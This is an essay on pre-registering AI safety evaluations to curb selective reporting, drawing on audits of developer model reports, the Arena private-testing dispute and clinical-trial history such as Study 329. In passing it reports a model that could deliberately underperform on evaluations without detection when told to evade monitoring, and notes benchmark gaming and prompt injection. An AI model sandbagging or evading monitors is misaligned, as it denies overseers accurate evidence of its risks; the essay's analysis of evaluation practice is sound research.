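# Pre-registration of AI safety evaluations as a defense against selective reporting

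## What is pre-registration, and what is it meant to prevent?

Pre-registration means depositing a time-stamped plan for a study before anyone knows the results. The plan sets out what the researchers will measure and how they will analyze the data, so readers can later compare the published report with it. US law requires registration for many clinical trials, and many psychologists and other social scientists took up the practice during the 2010s. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research, held 38 pre-registrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019.

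Several groups of researchers have proposed that AI developers pre-register their safety tests. A company that builds an AI model usually runs many of the tests itself, chooses which results to publish, and has a financial stake in those results. If it deposited a plan beforehand, outsiders could check the published results against it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions alter a model's measured safety, describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

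### Safety evaluations, model reports and safety cases

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, where the result bears on possible harm. Some evaluations measure capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests for abilities that may pose risks, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists typical questions, such as whether access to a model raises a malicious actor's chance of success. Other evaluations measure propensity, meaning how the model behaves when a request could lead to harm. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, uses the term "safety eval" only for propensity tests. Its examples include a user who asks for self-harm instructions and a user who innocently asks about the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could injure someone.

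In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as methods for evaluating biological risks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Red-teamers try to provoke the model into harmful behavior. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help on a task with people who do not. All of these methods involve many small decisions that affect the score. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to disclose, among other things, the exact version of the model, the instructions in its prompt, the "temperature" setting that controls how random its answers are, and whether a human or another AI model graded those answers.

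Developers publish the results in a model report, which many of them call a system card or model card. It accompanies a model's release and describes the tests and scores. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so it must also explain why the test results support that conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Selective reporting can undermine any step of such an argument, because a missing test result may have been the evidence against a claim on which the others depend.

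Regulators have mostly set goals for AI developers rather than giving them a list of required tests. According to *PREP-Eval*, a protocol that Carro, Burnell and colleagues proposed for registering AI evaluations, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk in question. Developers therefore decide which evaluations to run. Companies' own safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do about them, are similar. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies typically name dangerous capability levels and commit the company to testing whether its models are getting close to them.

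There is a decent reason for this latitude, which is that the science is too young for anyone to write a definitive list of tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game those benchmarks. A fixed list of tests would make such gaming easier. But flexibility also lets the developer choose the evidence, and the developer has the most to gain from a reassuring answer. Carro and colleagues compare the developer's position to that of a drug company, which also tests a product it hopes to sell.

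### Four forms of selective presentation

Selective presentation means choosing tests, conditions, analyses or results in a way that makes the evidence look better than the whole record would. It can happen even when every published number is accurate and the researchers act in good faith. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) attribute much of the problem to hindsight bias. People who have seen a result tend to believe they would have predicted it, and researchers can sincerely misremember what they set out to test.

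A developer testing an AI system for danger usually hopes to find nothing, whereas a psychologist or a drug company usually hopes to find an effect. A small or poorly designed experiment may miss a real effect, which is a problem for the psychologist but can suit the developer.

The simplest form of selective reporting is leaving a test out. For example, a developer might run six tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks and publish only the four with reassuring scores. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little information on why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others. A reader of such a card cannot tell whether four good results came from four tests or six.

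A developer can also publish every test but change the criterion after seeing the results. For example, a company might plan to treat 50% on a virology test as a warning sign, see its model score 55%, and then decide that the threshold should have been 70%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is partly a response to this worry. It asks model reports to state what results would have changed the conclusion, and gives full credit only if the report also states whether the developer had registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. A developer can change the scoring rule too, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that its choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety effect or reverse its direction.

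Another form of selective reporting is to publish only the best of several runs or versions. For example, a developer might run the same test four times and publish the run with the fewest harmful answers. A model's answers vary between runs, so each extra run is another chance to get a good result by luck. Suppose a model is dangerous enough that only one run in four would fall below the developer's threshold. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Scores also vary with the choice of questions, so a developer could try different sets and report the best result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which scores on similar sets of questions would be expected to fall, runs from 74% to 89%.

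Developers test models both before and after adding safeguards, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that reporting either set of results alone can mislead. Scores from the safeguarded model may hide what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, and scores from the earlier version don't show whether the safeguards work. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) extends the point to prompts and sampling settings, which experimenters can vary, deliberately or not, until they get the result they want.

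Finally, a developer can choose a test that is unlikely to reveal failures. For example, a company might send 100 harmful requests to a model that complies with one in a thousand, then report that it observed no harmful answers. If the model complies with a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In this example, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so a clean result was very likely. The company would need roughly 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register the failure rate they aim to detect, the kinds of harm they will look for and the criteria for the decision. Poor elicitation, like a small sample, can hide problems. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing power that testers use to bring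 out a model's full ability, and a model that receives little of it will look less capable than it is.

Unlike the other forms of selective reporting, choosing a weak test happens before there are any results. The developer can write the weak test into a plan and follow the plan exactly.

### Four tools that go by similar names

People use "pre-registration" loosely for several arrangements that do different jobs, and a proposal to "pre-register safety tests" could mean any of them.

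The most modest form of pre-registration is registering that a study exists. The researchers enter it in a registry, a database that outsiders can search, with a description and usually the main outcome they will measure. Clinical trial registries developed this way. When Nosek and colleagues wrote, the standards for trials required researchers to name their primary and secondary outcomes but not to supply a full analysis plan. This kind of entry mainly helps outsiders notice when a test has been left out. If a registry lists a virology test on a given model and the model report has no such test, outsiders at least know what to ask for, though they learn nothing about tests the developer never registered.

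Registering an analysis plan is more demanding. Nosek and colleagues define pre-registration in this stricter sense, as "committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the research outcomes." For an AI evaluation, the plan would fix details such as the model version, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the threshold. This makes it the natural remedy for changing criteria and for reporting only the best of several results. How well it works depends on the wording. Bakker and colleagues ask that a plan be specific, precise (open to only one reading) and exhaustive (ruling out any other procedure). Their example of a bad plan is a promise to use a well-known self-esteem questionnaire, which leaves the researchers free to drop or combine items in whatever way gives the best result. "An AI model will grade the answers" has the same defect, since it doesn't specify the model, its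 instructions or how borderline answers will be handled.

Neither kind of deposit obliges anyone to publish what they found. Mandatory results reporting adds that obligation, a duty to publish the outcome of every registered study. Nosek and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a researcher who registers every experiment properly and gets a positive result about once in twenty tries. The positive results may well be chance, but readers can see this only if they also hear about the negative ones. With developers, the worry is the reverse, that a model report will include nineteen clean tests and omit one alarming test.

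Bakker and colleagues count full reporting as part of pre-registration, which seems right as a definition of good practice, but repositories do not enforce it. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical routes to preregistration* that researchers can keep a plan private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework, and indefinitely on AsPredicted, another widely used platform. Someone could therefore file ten private plans and reveal only the one that produced the result they wanted.

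The registered report is the strictest of these arrangements. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before doing the study, as *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) explains. Reviewers criticize the plan and can ask for changes. If they are satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish the study whatever its result, provided the researchers carry it out properly. Reviewers then check the finished paper against the plan. More than 300 journals offered the format in 2022. Binney and colleagues rate it high on controlling both researcher bias and publication bias, and rate simple deposit in a repository low on both.

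For safety testing, the important feature is that an outsider reviews the design while it can still change. A reviewer can point out that 100 requests are too few, or that the model should have tools. None of the other arrangements gives an outsider that power. Carro and colleagues note that review also makes it harder to run a test quietly and "register" it afterwards, because a reviewer may require changes that the finished test lacks. AI developers do not normally submit model reports to journals, so an equivalent would need another reviewer, such as a government institute or an independent auditor, with the authority to require changes to a plan.

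| Tool | Leaving a test out | Changing the criterion | Reporting the best run or version | Choosing a weak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering that a study exists | Exposes a missing result, if the developer registered the test | Partly, if the entry names the main outcome | Only if each run or version has its own entry | No |
| Registering an analysis plan | Only for tests named in the plan | Yes, if the plan is precise | Yes, if it fixes the runs and versions | Exposes the design but does not improve it |
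| Mandatory results reporting | Yes, for registered tests | Only alongside a registered plan | Only if the duty covers every run and version | No |
| Registered report | Yes, for approved studies | Yes | Yes, if the approved plan fixes them | Yes, if the reviewers are competent |

### Deviations and exploratory work

Researchers may depart from a plan they have registered, though this is commonly misunderstood. Binney and colleagues call a pre-registration "a plan not a prison". The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that runs the Open Science Framework, says researchers can file a new version until they begin to analyze the data, preferably with a link to the old one and an explanation of what changed. After that, they may still analyze the data however they like, but they should label the additions as exploratory and report the original analyses as well.

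An analysis is confirmatory if the researchers planned it before they saw the results, and exploratory if they did not. Nosek and colleagues insist that science needs both and that pre-registration favors neither. AI safety testing probably needs a lot of exploration, since a red-teamer who notices odd behavior should investigate it even if that departs from the plan. The label matters because a pattern found by searching through the data is weaker evidence than one found by a planned test.

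Deviations can be innocent. Nosek and colleagues imagine a psychologist who plans to test 100 infants but recruits only 60, and some of them fall asleep, which her plan doesn't cover. She can report the changes and her reasons, and readers can judge whether they affected the result. An AI evaluator might find that a software fault spoiled a fifth of the runs. Readers may never learn that those runs took place if there was no registered plan. If there was one, and the evaluator reports the exclusions honestly, readers can ask whether the discarded runs contained the worst behavior.

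Pre-registration only helps if somebody compares the paper with the plan. According to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, researchers seldom follow their plans perfectly, and most deviations in psychology are either unreported or reported unsystematically. Registered reports make deviations easier to catch because reviewers see both the plan and the paper. For ordinary pre-registrations, Binney and colleagues found that few if any journals require editors or reviewers to look at the plan.

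## Do AI developers report safety tests selectively?

Developers publish incomplete accounts of their safety tests, and some of the gaps make their models look safer. It is much harder to show that developers omit details for that purpose, because an omission may be an oversight and a flattering choice may have an innocent motive. To show selective reporting, an outsider would need to know about results that the developer had but did not publish. The best evidence of that kind comes from a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes and has little to do with safety.

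### Missing detail

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to score the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them scored most of the tests independently, all three met to settle disagreements, and they then sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

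They picked some of the most detailed reports available, so their results probably overstate how much detail the industry as a whole provides. On the other hand, all three had helped write STREAM, which came out only after the developers had published these reports. A low score therefore means that the report lacks details, not that the developer ignored a standard it knew about.

Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of questions on biological risk. No test in Google's report met more than five.

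The companies also left out different information. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory problems. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. This looks more like poor coordination than concealment, since each company could have filled some of its gaps by following a rival's reporting practices.

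None of the reports included concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions about the model's capabilities, and this is the omission that matters most for pre-registration. Readers could learn that a developer considered its model to be below a danger threshold, but not what combination of scores would have changed that judgment. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't explain how they would combine. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and they don't ask for binding rules. They suggest that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, and revise it if they learn something new. Without at least such a set, outsiders cannot rule out that the developer would have reached the same conclusion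 whatever the scores.

Other developers disclosed less. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table compiled by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, includes one company that reported expert-designed tests and red-teaming for weapons risks but gave no details or numbers. Some reports were also late. According to Fortune (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, and OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the product. A late report can be complete, but people have already been using the model by the time it is published.

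### Choices that flatter the model

OpenAI's virology result shows how much a test's format can matter. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, suggesting that the new model was no better at this kind of work. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so it could no longer show an improvement.

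This does not prove selective reporting. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report appeared. OpenAI had also worked with an early version of the test, whose questions differed slightly. The easier format raised both scores, so a company trying to make its model look weak at virology would be unlikely to choose it. But it also hid the progress from one model to the next, and readers could not see that from the report. A registered plan would have shown whether OpenAI chose the format before or after it saw the scores.

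Google's choice of comparison had a similar effect. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. This comparison is rough, because the experts took the virology test in its harder format. Still, readers would get a very different impression of the same scores from learning that the model was about as good as an expert than from learning that it was somewhat better than the last model.

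Developers also choose whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed reports on models released mostly in 2024 and found that companies rarely published both sets of results. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for dangerous capabilities but did not report how well the safeguarded versions performed. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model, although customers could fine-tune it on unrestricted data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta summarized its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one sentence that didn't specify which version it tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation.

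Bowen and colleagues then ran a small experiment to show how seeing only one kind of result can mislead readers. They estimated what four models knew with multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models almost never refuse. They also sent each model 39 open-ended requests for dangerous chemical information and recorded how often it complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half the requests and o1 with 10–15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only about 55%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would think o1 and GPT-4o were equally risky, and one who saw only the compliance rates would think the same of o1 and Claude.

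Each company published the half of the results that its safety argument relied on. A company might reply that it needs only one half, because its model's refusal rate matters less if the model can't do serious harm even without safeguards, and the model's hidden abilities matter less if the safeguards are reliable. Bowen and colleagues answer that developers should learn whether their safeguards work before they build a model that needs them. That is a good argument about policy, but a company's motive for publishing a one-sided report may simply have been that its safety argument needed only those results.

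### Private testing on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena converts millions of these votes into a score for each model. Developers can test unreleased models there under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Arena published scores only for models that developers released, so a company could test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

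Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they could not show that Meta had chosen its model this way. To test whether the strategy would work, they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

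Arena correctly objected that the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues had simulated the benefit of private testing, and Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much they assumed the variants differed. Their paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

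The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favored a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if it had capacity to test them, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The paper acknowledges that Cohere employs several of its authors and competes on the leaderboard.

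Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark a score as "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores, so that every private variant's result would become public. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought Arena's first response left out the most interesting point, that vendors could submit dozens of models and publish only the best.

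Selection can inflate scores even when nobody intends it to. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and estimated how much of the top-ranked model's score on each was due to luck. The correction exceeded one percentage point on seven benchmarks, and on 12 the data were not enough to distinguish the top model from at least one rival.

All of this concerns how capable or likable a model is, but the same statistical problem applies to safety because harmful-answer rates are noisy too. A developer that tests ten versions and releases the one with the fewest harmful answers has probably helped its users. But it would be a mistake to publish the score used to choose that version as if it were a new measurement. Retesting the version on new questions would correct this, much as new votes do on Arena.

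The size of the effect doesn't carry over to safety tests, because it depends on how noisy the test is and how much the versions differ. Selective reporting is also harder to detect in safety tests. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because Meta was using somebody else's platform, but outsiders have no comparable record when a developer runs safety tests on its own computers.

### Model reports in 2026

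By 2026, the largest developers were publishing a lot of information about their models. *Silent Updates* (2026), an audit of nine AI providers, found that seven published numerical safety results and six compared successive versions of their models. For example, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reported changes in refusal rates and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 was more than 200 pages long.

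However, the audit found no public mechanism at any of the nine that tied the published results to the model customers were using. A developer can change a model without changing its name. Google's cloud service offers a name that automatically points to the latest stable version, so a customer may get a different model from the one described in the card. This is a gap in the evidence even if the developer tested every version.

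The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). The Transparency Index covers much besides safety tests, so the fall doesn't show that safety reporting in particular got worse. The gaps are larger for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an audit that identified 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four of which had any published safety evaluations.

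Auditors have also found problems in the more detailed reports. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, notes in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some headline results depend on internal tests, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Simula found the same practice across the industry, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and test questions leaking into training data. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's tests of dangerous autonomy and scheming, but found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

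OpenAI and Anthropic do publish unfavorable safety results. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. Anthropic, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnets. A company could still disclose several bad results and omit a worse one, but these disclosures make wholesale suppression less plausible.

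OpenAI's card also shows how many legitimate changes a developer can make to its tests and reported results. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had "saturated" them, scoring close to the maximum. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure further progress, though the tests could still reveal a decline. OpenAI also warned that scores from earlier cards were generally not comparable with the new ones because its policies, graders and datasets had changed. In the weeks after publication, it corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had distorted and added results from updated alignment tests.

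Readers know about those later changes because OpenAI keeps a dated log at the top of the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a similar log, which includes a correction to the setting at which one model had performed best. Both logs cover only changes made after publication. A registered plan would also record what the developer decided before the tests, when it made most of the choices that could affect the result.

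Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a developer should have run new tests. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses the update as a possible strain on that promise. A jump on a reasoning benchmark doesn't establish a new danger, but a reader would want to see safety results after a change like this.

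### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have defensible reasons for withholding some information. Test questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and so could a detailed account of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model. Publishing the questions can also make a test less reliable, because later models may be trained on the answers. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish one example from each test, with sensitive details removed, and show the full methods to an independent party that can vouch for them.

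Trade secrets are another reason, one that outsiders find harder to assess. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry information to rivals. Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence the month before. Another source told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

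Outside evaluators also have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations take up employees' time and can delay a release.

These reasons explain only some of the gaps. Secrecy may justify withholding a question about a pathogen, but it doesn't justify leaving out the number of questions or the expert scores, which a developer can often copy from the benchmark's original paper. Reporting how many times a test was run doesn't take long either. The missing falsification conditions probably have more to do with companies wanting to keep their judgment flexible.

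### What published reports cannot settle

None of these audits documents a developer hiding an alarming safety test result. They could hardly have done so, because the auditors worked mainly from what developers had published. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that collects test results from many sources and flags missing information, also covers only what researchers can derive from the published record.

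A reader usually cannot tell from a model report alone how many other tests or runs there were, whether the developer fixed its threshold before seeing the scores, or whether more skillful prompting would have changed the result. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risks of losing control of AI systems are themselves too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

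Charnock and colleagues argue that if outside evaluators had lasting access to the same version of a model, they could repeat the developer's tests, which would make it harder for the developer to publish only its best runs. The evaluators would still need to know which tests the developer had run.

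## Why did medicine require trials to be registered?

Medicine required registration because researchers and drug companies were publishing their good results and holding back many of the bad ones, and doctors could not tell. Statisticians had measured the problem by the mid-1980s, but it took scandals over the safety of widely used drugs to bring about a requirement. Leading journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and US law extended it to most drug trials in 2007.

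### Published trials and registered trials

Simes (1986), in *Publication bias*, used a registry of cancer trials to find out what the journals were missing. Investigators had entered their trials in advance, so a disappointing result could not keep a trial off the registry. Simes answered each of two questions about treatment twice, once with the trials he found by searching the literature and once with the registered trials.

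Both questions were about whether patients lived longer on a combination of chemotherapy drugs than on an alkylating agent, an older type of drug. In the published trials on advanced ovarian cancer, median survival was 16% longer with the combination, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02). In the registered trials, it was only 5% longer, which could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.25). For multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, the advantage fell from 26% in the published trials to 11% in the registered ones. Among myeloma patients with a poor outlook, it fell from 66% to 22% but remained significant.

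Simes called for an international registry of all clinical trials. His two examples could not show why some trials had gone unpublished, and a different set of trials might have given a different answer for some other reason. More direct evidence came from researchers who followed studies from the start to see which were published. *Publication bias: the problem that won't go away* (1993) combined four such investigations, covering 997 studies. The odds of publication were almost three times as high for studies with significant results as for the rest. Among the 280 controlled trials, the odds were about six times as high, though with a wide margin of error.

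In every case, the investigators, not journal editors, were responsible for the failure to publish. Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, report that researchers usually said they were "not interested" in the results. This made the problem hard for journals to fix. Editors offered "amnesties" for unpublished trials and set up journals for negative results, and statisticians tried to correct for the missing trials, but Dickersin and Chalmers judge that none of these efforts worked well.

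*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* recounts that Congress ordered a national registry in 1997. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. The law covered only trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions and did not require anyone to post results.

### Paroxetine and Study 329

GlaxoSmithKline sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil. US regulators had approved it only for adults, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and in 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. A 2001 journal article on a trial known as Study 329 had encouraged this use by concluding that the drug was safe and effective for depression at ages 12 to 18.

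In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. According to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint*, the company had run three placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine in young people with depression, and the drug had failed on the main measures in all of them. Before Study 329 began, the company had named two primary outcomes and five secondary ones. Paroxetine did not significantly outperform the placebo on either primary outcome, though it did on three of the secondary ones and on another measure that the company added to the analysis. In Study 377 it showed no significant advantage on any measure, and in Study 701 patients did better on the placebo than on paroxetine on the primary outcome.

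The company presented some information from Study 377 at a medical convention in 1999, but it had published neither that trial nor Study 701 by the time of the lawsuit. Spitzer quoted an internal 1998 document whose stated target was to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and limit any commercial damage. The document recommended publishing a full article only on Study 329. When that article appeared, a product manager told the sales force that the drug had shown "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents.

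The safety data were also hard to interpret. The company recorded suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a label that also covered crying and mood swings. In Study 329, 6.5% of patients on paroxetine had such an event, compared with 1.1% on placebo. The gaps were smaller in the other two trials. The company left much of this out of its letters to doctors who wrote to ask for information. One letter gave the rate for the paroxetine group in Study 329 but not for the placebo group, so a reader could not tell whether the drug had made any difference.

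These allegations were never tested at trial. GlaxoSmithKline called them "unfounded" and settled in August 2004 for $2.5 million, according to Psychiatric News' *GSK to Post All Study Results On Web Site* (2004). But the company had already given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the reports of all three trials in 2002, and had conceded to regulators that none of them had shown paroxetine to work better than the placebo overall. In 2003 the British regulator estimated that young patients on the drug had 1.5 to 3.2 times the risk of self-harm and potentially suicidal behavior, and advised against using it to treat depression in anyone under 18. Regulators had therefore seen the whole record when most doctors had seen only one favorable article.

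In 2015, independent researchers published *Restoring Study 329*, a reanalysis of the company's own data. They found that scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. They also found more suicidal thinking and behavior in the paroxetine group. For about a third of the 275 participants, they had the original case report forms, which trial staff fill in for each patient. As *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains, this let them move some events from vague categories such as "mood lability" to "suicidality".

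A list of trials alone would have shown outsiders that Studies 377 and 701 existed. They would have needed the original plan for Study 329 to see that the article had played down the trial's failed primary outcomes, and the patients' records to find the suicidal behavior.

In 2012, eleven years after the article on Study 329 was published, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The journal that published the 2001 article did not attach an expression of concern to it until 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

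The 2004 settlement was an early version of mandatory results reporting. Under the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, GlaxoSmithKline had to post summaries of every trial it had sponsored and completed since late December 2000, and of older trials that could affect a doctor's judgment about a drug it was promoting. For drugs already on the market, summaries of new trials were due within ten months of completion. The company's chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years, and the attorney general's office could ask for raw data at random. But the agreement bound only GlaxoSmithKline and did not require it to register its trial plans beforehand.

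### The journal editors' rule

In September 2004, weeks after the settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its 11 member journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers had called for registration for nearly two decades without success. Dickersin and Chalmers credit the paroxetine scandal with prompting the journals' decision.

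For trials that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, researchers had to register before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005. The editors defined a trial as any study that assigns people to an intervention or a comparison group to learn how the intervention affects health, so surgery and behavioral treatments counted as well as drugs. They exempted phase 1 trials, which are small early studies mainly of a drug's toxicity and how the body handles it.

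A registry had to be free to search, open to anyone who wanted to register, and run by a nonprofit organization with some way of checking the entries. Only ClinicalTrials.gov met these conditions at the time. Each entry had to name the treatment and the comparison, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the planned number of patients and the funding source. The editors expected companies to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their research plans to competitors, and answered that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks.

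Some companies registered their trials without giving useful information. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues complained in *Update on Trials Registration* (May 2005) that certain entries on ClinicalTrials.gov gave the drug's name as "investigational drug". The editors said they would reject registrations with missing or meaningless entries, and adopted a list of 20 required items that a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group had drawn up. One item was the primary outcome, including when researchers would measure it. Listing only "blood pressure", rather than "blood pressure at 12 months", would let researchers choose the month with the best result.

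There was good reason to require trials to register their outcomes. Dickersin and Chalmers describe a comparison of Danish trial protocols with the resulting articles, nearly two-thirds of which had added, dropped or changed at least one planned outcome. In a similar Canadian comparison, the primary outcome differed between protocol and article 40% of the time. In both comparisons, the articles were more likely to report an outcome in full if it significantly favored the new treatment.

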